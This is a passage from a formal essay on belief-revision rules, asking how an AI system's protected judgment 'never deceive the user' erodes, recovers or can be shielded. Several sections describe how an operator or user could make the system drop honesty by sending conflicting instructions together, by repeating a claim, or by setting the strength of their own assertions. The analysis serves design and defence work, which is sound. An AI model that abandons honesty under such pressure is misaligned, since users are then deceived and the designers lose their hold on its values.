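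The converse also holds. If a rule violates (D), then for some α there is an α-world w, not among the most plausible α-worlds, that starts out less plausible than some non-α-world v but becomes at least as plausible as v after the update on α. The judgment that is false only in w survives α. Before α, it would also have survived learning that either v or w was actual, but after α it would not. So among rules that satisfy AGM and C1 to C4, exactly those that satisfy (D) never erode any judgment.

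Since restrained revision is the only admissible rule that satisfies (D), it is also the only admissible rule that never erodes a judgment. Natural revision never erodes one either, but it is not admissible.

This makes the earlier dispute about the murder case more important. Darwiche and Pearl hold that both suspects are guilty. On their view, the belief that there was only one murderer survives either piece of evidence alone but not both in succession, so it erodes. Anyone who agrees with them about the case has to accept that some beliefs should erode, and would need a further reason to exempt moral ones.

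A rule that violates (D) need not erode h in particular. The judgment in the proof is false in only one world, and perhaps nobody cares about that judgment. Designers could use a rule that protects honesty and lets other judgments erode, but they would have to write the exception for honesty into the rule.

Outside the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, a revision can also erode a protected judgment by erasing differences in plausibility. *Iterated belief revision* calls such revisions *epiphanic* and gives the example of someone who thinks Mario is more likely to come from Brighton than from London, then learns that Mario is a pathological liar. Ceasing to favour Brighton may be sensible, but amnesic revision, which the paper classes as maximally epiphanic, erases almost all differences in plausibility. If the assistant accepts c under that rule, all the worlds except "h, c, not-d" become equally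 plausible, and h survives only 135 of the possible next inputs.

### Erosion by repetition

Darwiche and Pearl's own operator violates (D) and weakens h gradually. This version of the example keeps the same ordering of worlds but has larger gaps between them. The world "not-h, c, d" now has rank 4, and the four worlds above it have rank 6. The most plausible world still has rank 0, and the two worlds with h and exactly one of c and d still have rank 1.

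Each time the assistant accepts c, the rank of every c-world falls by the current rank of c, and the rank of every not-c-world rises by one. The outcome of a later update by d depends on which has the lower rank, "h, not-c, d" or "not-h, c, d".

| Times the assistant has accepted c | Rank of "h, not-c, d" | Rank of "not-h, c, d" | If it then accepts d | Firmness of h | Inputs that h survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
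| 0 | 1 | 4 | Keeps h | 4 | 225 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keeps h | 3 | 228 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Undecided about h | 3 | 212 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Believes not-h | 3 | 180 |

After one round of c, the worlds are in the same order as after restrained revision, and h is slightly better protected than at the start. In the next five rounds, the assistant is only told something it already believes, but by the end the worlds are in the order that lexicographic revision would have produced in one step, and h survives 156 inputs.

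The firmness of h falls from 4 to 3 when the assistant first accepts c and then stays at 3, while the protection set shrinks from 228 inputs to 180, so firmness alone does not show how much protection h has lost. Jin and Thielscher's general formula for how an update changes the firmness of other beliefs explains this pattern. When the most plausible world in which h fails is one where the input is true, the firmness of h drops by the rank of the input, which measures how surprising the input was. Once the assistant believes c, repeating it is no longer surprising, so the firmness of h stops falling. But each repetition still makes c firmer, and after enough of them, the assistant chooses c over h when d arrives and it cannot keep both.

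A larger gap only delays this. If "not-h, c, d" had started at rank 100 and the worlds above it at 102, accepting d would have left the assistant undecided about h after 98 rounds of c, and would have made it lose h after 99. An assistant that reads the same operator instruction at the start of every conversation, and accepts it as new evidence each time, could reach 99 rounds within a day. Re-asserting h once raises "not-h, c, d" by one rank, which cancels one repetition of c, so the designers would have to re-assert h as often as the operator repeats c.

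If three unconnected experts had said that confidentiality was a correct standard, and the assistant then became convinced that directness was correct too, it might reasonably give up honesty. It would not have that reason if a single operator had made the claim about confidentiality repeatedly.

Spohn's method, *conditionalization*, avoids the problem because each input comes with the firmness it should have afterwards. As Jin and Thielscher point out, this firmness replaces the old one instead of adding to it. If every round of c comes with firmness 1, the second and third rounds change nothing, and the assistant keeps h when it accepts d. But Spohn's method doesn't rule out erosion, because a single update by c with firmness 3 produces the same ranks as three rounds under Darwiche and Pearl's operator, and d then dislodges h.

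### One update or two?

With this ordering, an agent that uses natural or restrained revision keeps h if c and d arrive in succession, but gives up h if a single update contains both, as any AGM agent would.

There is a good argument for treating claims received one after another differently from claims received together. Boutilier considers someone diagnosing a faulty device. One test suggests that one component has failed, and a later test suggests that another has failed and the first has not. Revising by the conjunction of the two results would make no sense, because the later result is partly a reason to doubt the earlier one. But someone who asserts two claims together has said that both are true.

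But the theory doesn't define what counts as one update. Suppose an operator writes, "Keep these instructions confidential. Answer every question directly." If the assistant treats the message as one input, it gives up h. If it takes the sentences one at a time, under natural or restrained revision, it keeps h and gives up confidentiality. Under lexicographic revision the division doesn't matter here, because the assistant gives up h either way. Congruence ensures that the wording of an input makes no difference, but no AGM postulate covers how to divide a text into inputs.

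This limits the protection against anyone trying to overturn h, because a manipulative operator who knows about the conflict can assert c and d together. The guarantee is more useful against drift, where updates come from many people at different times and nobody has planned their combined effect.

Designers could also add "c and d" to the protection set in advance, using two updates under natural or restrained revision. The assistant first accepts that all three standards are correct, and then that c and d are not both correct. Neither update removes h, and the assistant ends with the same beliefs it started with. But the world where all three standards are correct is now the second most plausible, so the assistant would keep h after any of the 240 inputs that don't logically contradict it, including "c and d".

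The assistant has given up its belief that the three standards conflict, which seemed true, and has learned nothing that explains how it should answer a user who asks for the operator's instructions.

### Who pays for the protection?

When the assistant accepts c and then d, it keeps h by giving up c. Under natural and restrained revision, the same thing happens whenever h survives α and survives β but does not survive "α and β". In that case α and β must counteract, because the proof for restrained revision showed that h would otherwise survive the two together. The agent therefore rejects α, the earlier update.

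An operator who sends the instructions for c and d separately therefore never gets the assistant to accept both at once. If the operator notices that confidentiality has lapsed and repeats that instruction, the assistant accepts c again and drops d. This can continue indefinitely, and the assistant will believe h throughout.

The earlier update may also have been true and important. Suppose an assistant mistakenly believes that it should always reassure worried users, and has no view on whether any of them need urgent medical care. It then learns that some do, which alone leaves the mistaken judgment in place. Later it accepts that if some worried users need urgent care, it should not always reassure them. This is also harmless alone, because the assistant could accept it by supposing that none of them need urgent care. Under natural and restrained revision, the assistant supposes this even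 though it has learned otherwise, so it keeps the mistaken judgment and drops the medical fact. If the two premises had come in the other order, it would have kept the fact and dropped the moral premise.

Under lexicographic revision the assistant would have given up the mistaken judgment in either order. The feature of the rule that makes the assistant lose h after c and d also lets it follow an argument one premise at a time. Natural and restrained revision treat an argument and an unlucky combination of instructions the same way, so they protect mistaken judgments as well as sound ones.

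They also protect only the sentence, not its applications. Suppose the assistant accepts that letting users believe they are talking to a person does not count as deception. It can still hold "never deceive the user", so the update is harmless by the definition used here, but the judgment now forbids less. Designers who want to protect that application would have to give the assistant a separate judgment about it and check that judgment's protection set too.

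### Judgments that the agent learns later

The proof can start from the state just after the designers taught h, so h need not have been there from the beginning. The guarantee then covers any update that h survives in that state.

This can be enough. In the earlier example of the human persona, the assistant lost h under lexicographic revision after three later inputs. Each input is harmless alone once the assistant has accepted h, so the assistant keeps h under natural and restrained revision. It drops the claim that the persona is human but keeps the persona, which is probably what the designers would have wanted.

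Booth and Meyer also prove that, under restrained revision, if an agent's new beliefs contradict the ones they replaced, and every later input is consistent with both the old set and the new one, the agent keeps all the new beliefs. Unrelated information that arrives later therefore does not undo a correction.

But a late correction may have little protection to preserve. Consider the assistant that initially rejected h, accepted it as a correction under natural revision, and believes that the user is an adult. With two basic sentences there are 15 possible inputs. The corrected judgment survives nine of them, compared with 12 for an assistant that has believed h since its founding ordering, and it does not survive the news that the user is a child. No series of harmless updates will reduce the number below nine, but that guarantee doesn't raise it to 12. Under lexicographic revision, the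 correction would have survived 12 inputs immediately, but the next harmless update could have started to reduce that number.

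## What happens after an update contradicts a protected judgment outright?

Natural and restrained revision guarantee h, the judgment that the assistant should never deceive the user, against erosion only until the first update that overturns it. Because every rule so far satisfies Success, accepting not-h is enough to make an agent stop believing h, however entrenched h was. The rules differ in how h can come back and in how well protected it then is.

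When the assistant accepts not-h in its original state, the most plausible world that fits is "not-h, c, d". It therefore also comes to believe that it should keep the operator's instructions confidential (c) and answer every question directly (d), although nobody has told it either. This is because a conflict between c and d is the most plausible way for honesty to fail. All three rules give this result, but they rank the other worlds differently.

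| Level | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | not-h, c, d | not-h, c, d | not-h, c, d |
| 1 | h, not-c, not-d | h, not-c, not-d | the other three not-h worlds |
| 2 | h with exactly one of c and d | h with exactly one of c and d | h, not-c, not-d |
| 3 | h, c, d; and the other three not-h worlds | the other three not-h worlds | h with exactly one of c and d |
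| 4 | (none) | h, c, d | h, c, d |

### Recovery without a retraction

Suppose the operator now announces that its instructions are no longer secret, and the assistant accepts not-c. Under natural and restrained revision, the best not-c world is "h, not-c, not-d", so the assistant believes h again even though nobody has withdrawn not-h. Under lexicographic revision, honesty fails in both of the best not-c worlds, so the assistant still believes not-h.

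The same thing happens with any input β that conflicts with what the agent believes after not-h, provided h would have survived β had β come first. For natural revision, this follows from CB, which requires the agent to end up with the beliefs that β alone would have produced. For restrained revision, it follows because β and not-h counteract. Accepting not-h alone would lead the agent to reject β, and accepting β alone would lead it to believe h and so reject not-h. When two inputs counteract, the agent ends up with the beliefs that the later one alone would have produced, and those include h.

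In the assistant's case, 127 of the 255 possible inputs conflict with its beliefs after not-h. Under natural and restrained revision, h returns after 113 of them. Under lexicographic revision, h returns after only the 15 that logically entail it. Under Darwiche and Pearl's own operator, h also returns after only those 15, but another 56 leave the assistant undecided about h.

This recovery is welcome only if h was right. If a manipulative user talked the assistant out of honesty, the next surprise on almost any subject will probably undo the damage. But h may have been the mistake and not-h the correction, as with the assistant that wrongly believed it should always reassure worried users. If its designers teach it the opposite, a surprise on an unrelated subject can also bring back the mistaken judgment.

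Under lexicographic revision, not-h stays in force until newer inputs that the agent keeps jointly rule it out, even if none does so alone. For example, the assistant might accept that honesty could fail only if confidentiality were a correct standard, and then learn that confidentiality is not one. Each claim is consistent with not-h, but together they entail h. The assistant recovers h because it has accepted an argument for it, whereas under natural revision, learning that confidentiality is not a correct standard would have been enough.

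### What does re-assertion restore?

Designers who noticed the problem would probably assert h again rather than wait for a lucky surprise. Since h contradicts not-h, C2 applies, and the assistant must end up with the beliefs that h alone would have produced in its original state. It believes h, not-c and not-d, just as it did at the start, and loses the conclusions it had drawn about c and d.

Most people think a reversal should work as it does in an example from Darwiche and Pearl that Jin and Thielscher use in *Reinforcement Belief Revision*. You meet a woman who seems both smart and rich. You then get evidence that she is not smart, followed by evidence that she is smart after all. None of this should change your opinion about whether she is rich, and in Jin and Thielscher's calculation, your belief that she is rich is exactly as firm at the end as it was at the beginning.

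However, C2 restores only the beliefs. Here is the assistant's ordering after natural revision by not-h and then by h.

| Level | Worlds after not-h, then h |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | h, not-c, not-d |
| 1 | not-h, c, d |
| 2 | h, c, not-d; and h, not-c, d |
| 3 (least plausible) | h, c, d; and the other three not-h worlds |

If the assistant now accepts c, it loses h, because the best c-world is "not-h, c, d". Before the exchange, both c and d were harmless. The contradiction moved "not-h, c, d" from level 2 to the bottom, and the re-assertion put only one h-world back underneath it. The two worlds that used to protect h against c and d are now behind it. h survives 177 inputs, compared with 225 at the start. Restrained revision gives the same number, and its ordering differs only in that "h, c, d" falls behind the three worlds it used to tie with.

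Someone who asked the assistant about honesty, confidentiality and directness would find its answers fully restored. They would see the damage only if they retested it on updates it had already passed.

A second round of not-h and h changes nothing further, because the worlds return to the same positions, but a different contradiction can. Suppose the assistant next accepts that honesty is not a correct standard and that c and d are not both correct, and its designers again respond with h. All four not-h worlds now lie directly above "h, not-c, not-d". Under both natural and restrained revision, h survives only 135 inputs. The designers have restored h after every contradiction, yet almost any input that rules out the assistant's current view of c and d would now make it give up h.

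Lexicographic revision has the opposite effect. When the designers re-assert h, all four h-worlds move below all four not-h worlds, regardless of earlier updates. The assistant then keeps h after any input consistent with it, or 240 of the 255 inputs. These include "c and d", the combination that overturned h in the assistant's original state. A contradiction followed by a re-assertion therefore leaves h better protected than it was originally, although later inputs can erode that protection.

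With Darwiche and Pearl's operator, the outcome depends on how many times the designers re-assert h. After an update with not-h and one re-assertion of h, the firmness of h is 1, down from 2, and accepting c would leave the assistant undecided about honesty. A second re-assertion returns every world to its original rank, because the operator shifts all the h-worlds by one amount and all the not-h worlds by another, so an exchange about h can change only the gap between the two groups. If h started with firmness 100, one contradiction and one re-assertion would reduce it to 1, and the designers would need another 99 re-assertions to restore it.

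Jin and Thielscher's more general operator, in which each input has its own strength, avoids the repetition. After a contradiction, the firmness of h equals the strength of the next input that asserts it, so a single re-assertion of strength 2 would restore the assistant's original ranks. But a contradiction by an unreliable source still erases all of h's earlier firmness, and the designers can restore it only if they know what it was.

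### Re-asserting a judgment the agent still holds

Designers might prefer to strengthen h before an update contradicts it, much as developers replay safety examples in training (covered in a later section). How much this helps varies greatly between rules. The table gives the number of inputs that h survives, starting from 225.

| Rule | After h | After h twice | After not-h, then h | After not-h, then h twice |
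|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 225 | 225 | 177 | 177 |
| Restrained | 232 | 232 | 177 | 177 |
| Lexicographic | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Darwiche and Pearl's operator | 232 | 240 | 177 | 225 |

Re-asserting a belief does nothing under natural revision. Under restrained revision it breaks ties, but only once, in favor of whichever of h and not-h arrives first. If the designers had re-asserted h before the contradiction, h would have survived 184 inputs after the exchange instead of 177, but c and d would still have overturned it.

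Re-asserting h has the largest effect under lexicographic revision, where it gives h priority over everything the assistant has accepted so far. It can also reverse erosion. In the previous section, lexicographic revision by c reduced the number of inputs that h survives from 225 to 156. If the designers then re-assert h, the number rises to 240 and the assistant still believes c. If d arrives next, the assistant accepts all three standards. The effect wears off as new inputs come in, so designers would have to re-assert h regularly. If they re-asserted it after every update, h would never have more than one newer input ranked above it, and only an input that directly contradicted h could remove it.

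Under Darwiche and Pearl's operator, each re-assertion of h raises its firmness by one rank. After two re-assertions, h already survives all 240 inputs that are consistent with it, so further repetition cannot enlarge the protection set, though it still increases the firmness that later updates must overcome. But a manipulative user's tenth repetition of not-h counts as much as the designers' tenth reminder of h.

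### Which orderings can a series of updates produce?

Beyond the particular sequences compared so far, Liberatore asks in *Iterated belief revision* which orderings an agent can reach from a given starting ordering by some sequence of revisions. He calls these possibilities the *abilities* of a rule. They concern what some series of inputs could bring about, unlike postulates, which state what an agent must do in response to a given input.

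Liberatore shows that under natural, restrained and lexicographic revision alike, some series of updates completely reverses the agent's plausibility ordering, so that the least plausible worlds become the most plausible and so on through every level. He calls this ability *damascan*. He also shows that no series of updates under any of the three can make two worlds equally plausible if they were not so at the start.

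The proof of the first result uses inputs that are each true in exactly the worlds on one level. When the agent accepts such an input, all of those worlds move together to the bottom, the most plausible position, and the other worlds keep their order. The three rules agree on these inputs because natural revision moves the most plausible worlds where the input is true, which here are all of them, and the other two rules have no further worlds to move. The agent can produce any order of the levels by accepting the inputs in reverse, starting with the one for the level that should end up least plausible.

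For the assistant, three inputs are enough:

1. Honesty is correct, together with exactly one of c and d.
2. Both c and d are correct, and honesty is not.
3. Either all three standards are correct, or honesty is not and at most one of the others is.

After these inputs, the world the assistant originally believed in, "h, not-c, not-d", is the least plausible. This can happen to any initial ordering, so placing a judgment deep in that ordering cannot protect it against every series of inputs. But the theorem shows only that such a series exists. Nobody would assert the third input by accident, and as the number of basic sentences grows, the descriptions of whole levels would quickly become absurdly long. Liberatore asks how natural such sequences are, and suggests that the number of revisions needed for a change may matter as much as whether the change is possible.

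The second result holds because the three rules can split levels but never merge them. Under natural revision, the new bottom level consists of worlds that all came from one old level, and every other level is an old one with perhaps some worlds missing. Lexicographic revision splits each old level into the worlds that fit the input and those that don't. Restrained revision does the same after moving the best worlds to the bottom. So two worlds that share a level after the last update must have shared one from the start.

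Together, the two arguments prove that, under each of the three rules, an agent can get from one ordering to another exactly when the new ordering does not tie any worlds that the old one ranked differently.

Designers can use the same method to make repairs. Suppose the assistant has accepted not-h and then h under natural revision, and c would now overturn h. The designers can restore the original ordering by asserting first that h and exactly one of c and d are true, and then that h is true and both c and d are false. Under restrained revision, these two updates restore the original protection set, but the world "h, c, d" stays behind the worlds it once tied with. Re-asserting h by itself, however many times, could not achieve either result. But the designers need to know the ordering to choose the updates, and between the two updates the assistant has to believe that exactly one of c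 and d is true, which the designers may think is false.

Once an agent has revised by h or by not-h under restrained or lexicographic revision, no h-world will ever again be tied with a not-h world, so the agent can never again be undecided about honesty. For example, if an assistant began with no view and heard one bad argument for deception, later updates could persuade it back to honesty but could not return it to having no view. Natural revision breaks fewer ties, so some later input may still leave the agent undecided.

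Liberatore also proves that an agent cannot become completely ignorant, with all worlds on one level, under any rule that obeys Success and makes no change when the input is a tautology. Suppose that accepting α put every world on the bottom level. By Success, α would be true in all of them, so it would be a tautology. But accepting a tautology changes nothing, so the agent must have been completely ignorant already.

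### Excluding worlds for good

A stronger guarantee requires a different kind of rule, such as one that removes the worlds in which honesty fails, so that no later input can bring them back. Segerberg's *Irrevocable Belief Revision in Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (1998) introduced this as a model of some features of suppositional reasoning, as when people in a debate accept a premise for the sake of argument and agree not to reopen it. Fermé's *Irrevocable belief revision and epistemic entrenchment* (2000) restated the idea in terms of entrenchment, with an irrevocable belief as entrenched as a logical truth. Gärdenfors and Makinson had reserved that position for logical truths.

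If the assistant accepts h irrevocably, only the four h-worlds remain, in their original order. It then keeps h after all 240 inputs consistent with h, as it would after lexicographic revision, but now no later update can reduce that number.

The other 15 cause the problem. If the assistant obeys Success and accepts not-h, no world is left in which all its beliefs are true. It then believes h, not-h and every other sentence, which violates the AGM postulate of Consistency. A user can now make the assistant's whole set of beliefs useless with the same sentence that previously made it drop one moral judgment. Irrevocable revision therefore protects h only if something else stops the assistant from accepting not-h.

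If the assistant accepted every input irrevocably, h, c and d would leave it with a single world, and the first correction on any of the three subjects would leave it with none. If designers reserve irrevocable acceptance for a few judgments, they have to be certain of them, because a mistaken one can't be corrected later.

Liberatore analyses a related rule, *radical revision*, which puts the rejected worlds on a final level, along with whatever was on the least plausible level beforehand, and treats them all as impossible. When the assistant accepts h in this way, the four not-h worlds and the world "h, c, d" go to the final level. If a later input is true only in worlds on that level, it makes all worlds equally plausible rather than producing a contradiction, and the agent is left with no beliefs except logical truths.

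Under radical revision, an assistant that is told not-h forgets everything, including honesty. If it is told not-h again, it accepts not-h and treats the h-worlds as impossible. The designers can reverse this only by asserting h twice, once to erase everything and once more to be believed. Worlds ruled impossible can therefore return, but only if the assistant loses everything else it believed. It also never recovers its old ability to discriminate between worlds, because Liberatore proves that after the ordering has been flat, further radical revisions can produce at most two levels.

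Both rules also conflict with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, and Rott leaves radical revision out of his comparison for that reason. C2 requires an agent that accepts h and then not-h to hold the beliefs that not-h alone would have produced. An agent that has discarded the not-h worlds, or the differences among them, no longer has the information to do so.

### Setting the strength of an input by comparison

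In *Revision by comparison*, Fermé and Rott (2004) look for a middle course between treating all inputs alike and attaching numbers to them. Each input β comes with a *reference sentence* α, and the agent is to accept β at least as firmly as α. In their example, a colleague says that Graham is negotiating with a certain company. You may not know what number to give this report, but you can ask whether your colleague is at least as sure of it as of some other report about Graham.

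In terms of worlds, the agent finds the most plausible world in which α is false. Any world that is more plausible than this one and in which β is false moves up to the same level. What happens to the agent's beliefs depends on how entrenched α is:

- If α is more entrenched than both β and not-β, the agent accepts β and its new beliefs are those of an ordinary AGM revision.
- If β is already at least as entrenched as α, nothing changes.
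- If not-β is at least as entrenched as α, and α is not irrevocable, the agent does not accept β. It gives up α instead, along with every other belief that is no more entrenched than α.
- If α and not-β are both irrevocable, the agent ends up believing everything.

In the third case, h can survive a direct contradiction. Suppose a user tells the assistant not-h, and the assistant treats the claim as only as credible as its own belief that confidentiality is not a correct standard (not-c). The assistant keeps h, because h is more entrenched than not-c in the original ordering. But it gives up not-c, and also not-d, which was unrelated to the claim but equally entrenched. It now has no view on confidentiality or directness, except that they are not both correct. If the user repeats the claim with the same reference sentence, nothing further changes, because the assistant no longer believes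 not-c.

Giving up not-c makes some sense. If the user's word was as good as the evidence for not-c, and the assistant does not trust the user's word, it has reason to doubt not-c as well. The loss of not-d is harder to justify.

Designers can also use the method in the other direction, to make h firmer. The assistant's belief that the three standards are not all correct is more entrenched than h. If the designers tell it to hold h at least as firmly as that belief, "not-h, c, d" moves up to level 3. An update by "c and d" would then leave the assistant undecided about h, whereas before it would have come to believe not-h. If the reference sentence is a tautology, h becomes irrevocable, so irrevocable revision is a limiting case of this method.

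The assistant loses information here too. All four not-h worlds are now ranked equally, so it no longer has any view about why honesty might fail. Fermé and Rott count this among their method's main problems, because an agent's ordering tends to become coarser with repeated revisions. This coarsening also makes the method violate the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, and Rott later designed bounded revision to avoid violating them. Another problem is that an agent starting in complete ignorance has only logical truths as firm reference sentences. Fermé and Rott suggest combining the method with a rule that adds distinctions, such as natural revision, but they acknowledge that someone would then have to decide when to use each.

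For a protected judgment, the choice of reference sentence matters most. A user who wanted the assistant to accept not-h could ask it to hold not-h as firmly as its belief that the three standards are not all correct. That belief is more entrenched than h, so the revision would succeed. Fermé and Rott doubt that an agent is always free to choose the reference sentence. For an assistant, it matters more who else may choose it, because h is no safer than before if users can set the strength of their own claims.

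Designers could instead have the assistant reject some inputs. In *credibility-limited revision*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an agent changes its beliefs only if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences. But if that set leaves out the sentences that would correct a mistaken judgment, that judgment is as protected as a sound one.

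## What does preserving old entrenchment cost in the ability to learn?

An agent that refuses some inputs may never learn that a protected judgment is wrong. Natural and restrained revision accept every input, but an agent that uses either rule can still miss the truth forever, even if everything it hears is true.

Formal learning theory tests rules for this failure. An agent receives an unending stream of reports about the actual world. It succeeds if it eventually believes exactly what is true and never changes its mind again, though it doesn't have to know when it has reached that point. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, on his web page *Kevin Kelly*, calls it astounding that nobody had asked whether the rules proposed for rational revision are good at finding true beliefs.

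### Inductive amnesia

In the 1990s, as Aravanis recounts, Kelly showed that stricter forms of minimal change can substantially restrict what an agent can learn. In a 1999 article, Kelly called the problem *inductive amnesia*, because such an agent can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past.

A small example shows how this happens under natural revision. An assistant checks every morning whether a supplier's safety certificate is valid. Once the certificate lapses, it never becomes valid again, so there is one world for each day on which it could lapse and one in which it never does.

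Suppose the assistant starts out believing that the certificate will never lapse, and considers all possible days of lapse equally plausible. Each morning for nine days, it checks the certificate and finds it valid. It already expected this, so natural revision leaves its plausibility ordering unchanged. On day 10, it finds that the certificate has lapsed. The most plausible worlds are now those with a lapse on day 10 or any earlier day, all still equally plausible. The assistant correctly predicts that the certificate will stay invalid, but it no longer has a view on whether the certificate was valid on the previous nine days.

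Now suppose all the worlds start out tied. Each check then moves the worlds that fit it below the rest, so the assistant remembers every result. But if the certificate never lapses, the assistant never comes to believe that it won't, because worlds where it lapses after the latest check are still tied with the true one.

No ordering that gives every set of worlds a most plausible level avoids both problems. Once the assistant believes that the certificate will never lapse, further valid results do not change the ordering. A lapse on some future day k is at least as plausible as a lapse on any other future day. If the certificate lapses on the day after k, a lapse on day k is also consistent with the news and at least as plausible, so the assistant does not remember that the certificate was valid on day k.

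Lexicographic and restrained revision both avoid amnesia here. If the assistant starts from the first ordering, each valid result moves lapses on later days ahead of a lapse on the day just checked, so when the lapse comes, the assistant can date it correctly.

### Which rules can learn whatever is learnable?

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, test three rules under ideal conditions, in which every report is true and every possible true report eventually arrives. They call a rule *universal* if, whenever some method can learn which world is actual, the rule can too, given a suitable starting ordering. Lexicographic revision and *conditioning*, which deletes every world that the input rules out, as irrevocable revision does, are both universal, but natural revision, which they call minimal revision, is not.

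Their counterexample has three worlds. In terms of the assistant's standards, either only c (keep the operator's instructions confidential) is correct, only d (answer every question directly) is correct, or both are. Reports can endorse a standard but never reject one, so if only c is correct, every report the assistant ever receives endorses c.

To settle on "only c", the assistant must start out finding it more plausible than "both", because "both" fits every report and would otherwise never fall behind. For the same reason, "only d" must start ahead of "both". Now suppose both standards are correct. Under natural revision, each report of c makes "only c" the most plausible option and each report of d makes "only d" the most plausible, so the assistant never believes both. Under lexicographic revision, the assistant does come to believe both, because c puts "both" ahead of "only d" and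 d then puts it ahead of "only c" as well.

Nobody seems to have tested restrained revision in this way. Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, know of only one earlier study of how well rules for iterated change find the truth, by Baltag and colleagues, and neither study covers restrained revision. But the definition of restrained revision shows that it fails on the same three worlds. "Both" starts out strictly less plausible than the other two, and restrained revision lets a world overtake a more plausible one only if the overtaking world is among the most plausible worlds that fit the input.

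The failure follows from the result that natural and restrained revision never erode a judgment. The assistant has to start out believing that c and d are not both correct. That judgment survives c alone and d alone, so under these rules it survives any series of the two, even though it is false. By the same argument, no rule that satisfies the AGM postulates and C1 to C4 can be universal if it never erodes any judgment.

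Universality means only that some suitable ordering exists, and with infinitely many worlds that ordering may have no most plausible world. Suppose the assistant hears only true upper bounds on its spending limit, such as "at most £100". If it starts by believing that the limit is £50 and the real limit is £80, no report will contradict that belief. To be sure of learning the real limit, it would have to rank higher limits as more plausible without end, so that no limit was the most plausible. Baltag and colleagues prove that no AGM-like rule is universal without such orderings.

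Natural revision can also fail to learn from true reports about the agent's own beliefs. Aravanis summarises a proof by Baltag and Smets that, with finitely many worlds, beliefs converge under repeated truthful updates if the agent uses conditioning or lexicographic revision, but not, in general, if it uses natural revision. For example, suppose an assistant thinks that an office is in Leeds, finds York the next most plausible and Hull the least, and the office is in fact in Hull. A colleague keeps saying, truthfully, "You are wrong about where it is." Under natural revision the assistant alternates between York and Leeds forever, whereas under lexicographic revision it reaches Hull after two corrections.

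### When natural revision succeeds

Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, show that natural revision can learn in many situations. It succeeds whenever each world has a finite set of reports that are all true together in that world and no other. With finitely many worlds, this condition holds if the negation of every reportable claim is also reportable. The three-world example does not meet the condition because every report that is true in "only c" is also true in "both".

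Their proof starts with all worlds tied. The actual world stays at the most plausible level because every report is true in it. Any other world becomes less plausible than the actual world once a report rules it out, and it remains less plausible after later reports. This last step needs only C1 and C3, so restrained revision succeeds here too.

An agent that starts with all worlds tied believes only logical truths, so it has no protected judgments. Other starting orderings sometimes allow an agent to learn the truth, but Baccini and colleagues show that with two basic sentences, and reports about each sentence and its negation, only the completely tied ordering does. Take the earlier assistant whose founding ordering favoured h (never deceive the user) and a (the user is an adult). If both are false, it hears not-h and not-a. It accepts not-h while still believing a, then accepts not-a but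 goes back to believing h. It never believes both truths at once, because the ordering that makes h a founding judgment also prevents the actual world from becoming the most plausible one.

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, tested the rules on randomly generated problems with about five worlds and a random starting ordering, in series of 200 tests. Lexicographic revision found the actual world in 97–99% of tests, conditioning in 94–98%, and natural revision in 77–82%. Even the universal rules sometimes failed because some of the problems were unlearnable.

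They also studied another way of protecting chosen beliefs, in which the agent ignores contrary information until it has heard it a set number of times. This makes all three rules strictly weaker learners, because the agent may never accept a truth it hears only once. The rules lose no learning ability if every truth is repeated endlessly, but the agent will also accept a falsehood that someone repeats often enough.

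### When some reports are false

Baltag and colleagues also allow finitely many errors, provided that a later report corrects each one. Conditioning fails in this setting because a single false report can permanently delete the actual world. Lexicographic revision still succeeds if the negation of every reportable claim is also reportable. Once the correction arrives, the ordering is the same as it would have been without the error, regardless of which reports came in between. This is more than C2 guarantees.

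Natural revision fails even with two basic sentences. Baccini and colleagues give a sequence that can be told about a user who is an adult and is not at work. Starting with all four worlds tied, the assistant hears:

1. The user is at work (false).
2. The user is not an adult (false).
3. The user is an adult.
4. The user is not at work, repeated forever.

Under natural revision, the assistant ends up with no view on whether the user is an adult. Restrained revision does worse. The assistant ends up believing that the user is not an adult, the error that the third report corrected. The second report had broken the tie between the two worlds where the user is not at work, and the correction did not reverse their order.

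Restrained revision would also fail with any other starting ordering. After one report about each sentence, no two of the four worlds are tied, so one is strictly the least plausible. If that world is actual, each of the two true reports about it also fits a more plausible world, which becomes the most plausible instead.

The table shows which rules can learn everything learnable in each setting, given a suitable starting ordering.

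| Rule | True reports only | True reports only, finitely many worlds, negations reportable | Finitely many errors, all corrected, negations reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrained | No | Yes | No |
| Natural | No | Yes | No |

### Does the cost carry over to moral judgments?

All these results assume there is a fact to converge on. If moral judgments are true or false, the actual world is the one that contains the correct standards. If they are commitments, an agent that never converges has made no mistake. Its designers may still want it to settle on whatever standards they finally settle on, and the theorems would apply to that goal as long as the designers do settle. The theorems do not apply to mere changes of preference. If an operator wants a formal tone in March and an informal one in June, neither instruction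 was an error, and no single world fits both.

The assumption that every true report eventually arrives is harder to defend for morality. People disagree about whether anyone can observe moral facts, and no assistant receives a complete list of them. The negative results are therefore more informative than the positive ones. If natural revision can miss the truth even when the reports are perfect, worse reports are unlikely to help. Lexicographic revision succeeds under perfect conditions, but that is little evidence that it would succeed under ordinary ones.

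The results on errors also assume that errors eventually stop. But a manipulative user can keep asserting not-h as often as the designers assert h, and then no rule that obeys Success lets the assistant settle on either. Schwind and colleagues conclude that revision is the wrong tool for finding the truth from unreliable sources, because a single false report makes the agent's beliefs false even after hundreds of true ones.

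They propose *improvement operators*, which make an input more plausible without requiring the agent to believe it. Their simplest operator adds one to the rank of every world in which the input is false, then lowers all ranks equally so that the best world has rank 0. In the assistant's original state, h has firmness 2. The first assertion of not-h would reduce its firmness to 1, the second would leave the assistant undecided, and only the third would make it believe not-h.

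Schwind and colleagues prove that an agent's probability of identifying the actual world approaches 1 as reports accumulate, if each report is more likely, by some fixed margin, to fit the actual world than to fit any other given world. In simulations with 64 worlds and a margin of 20 percentage points, the agent converged after fewer than 50 reports on average. However, the proof assumes independent reports, so it doesn't cover a user who repeats one claim 50 times or opens 50 accounts. Designers also could no longer correct a firmly held judgment in one step.

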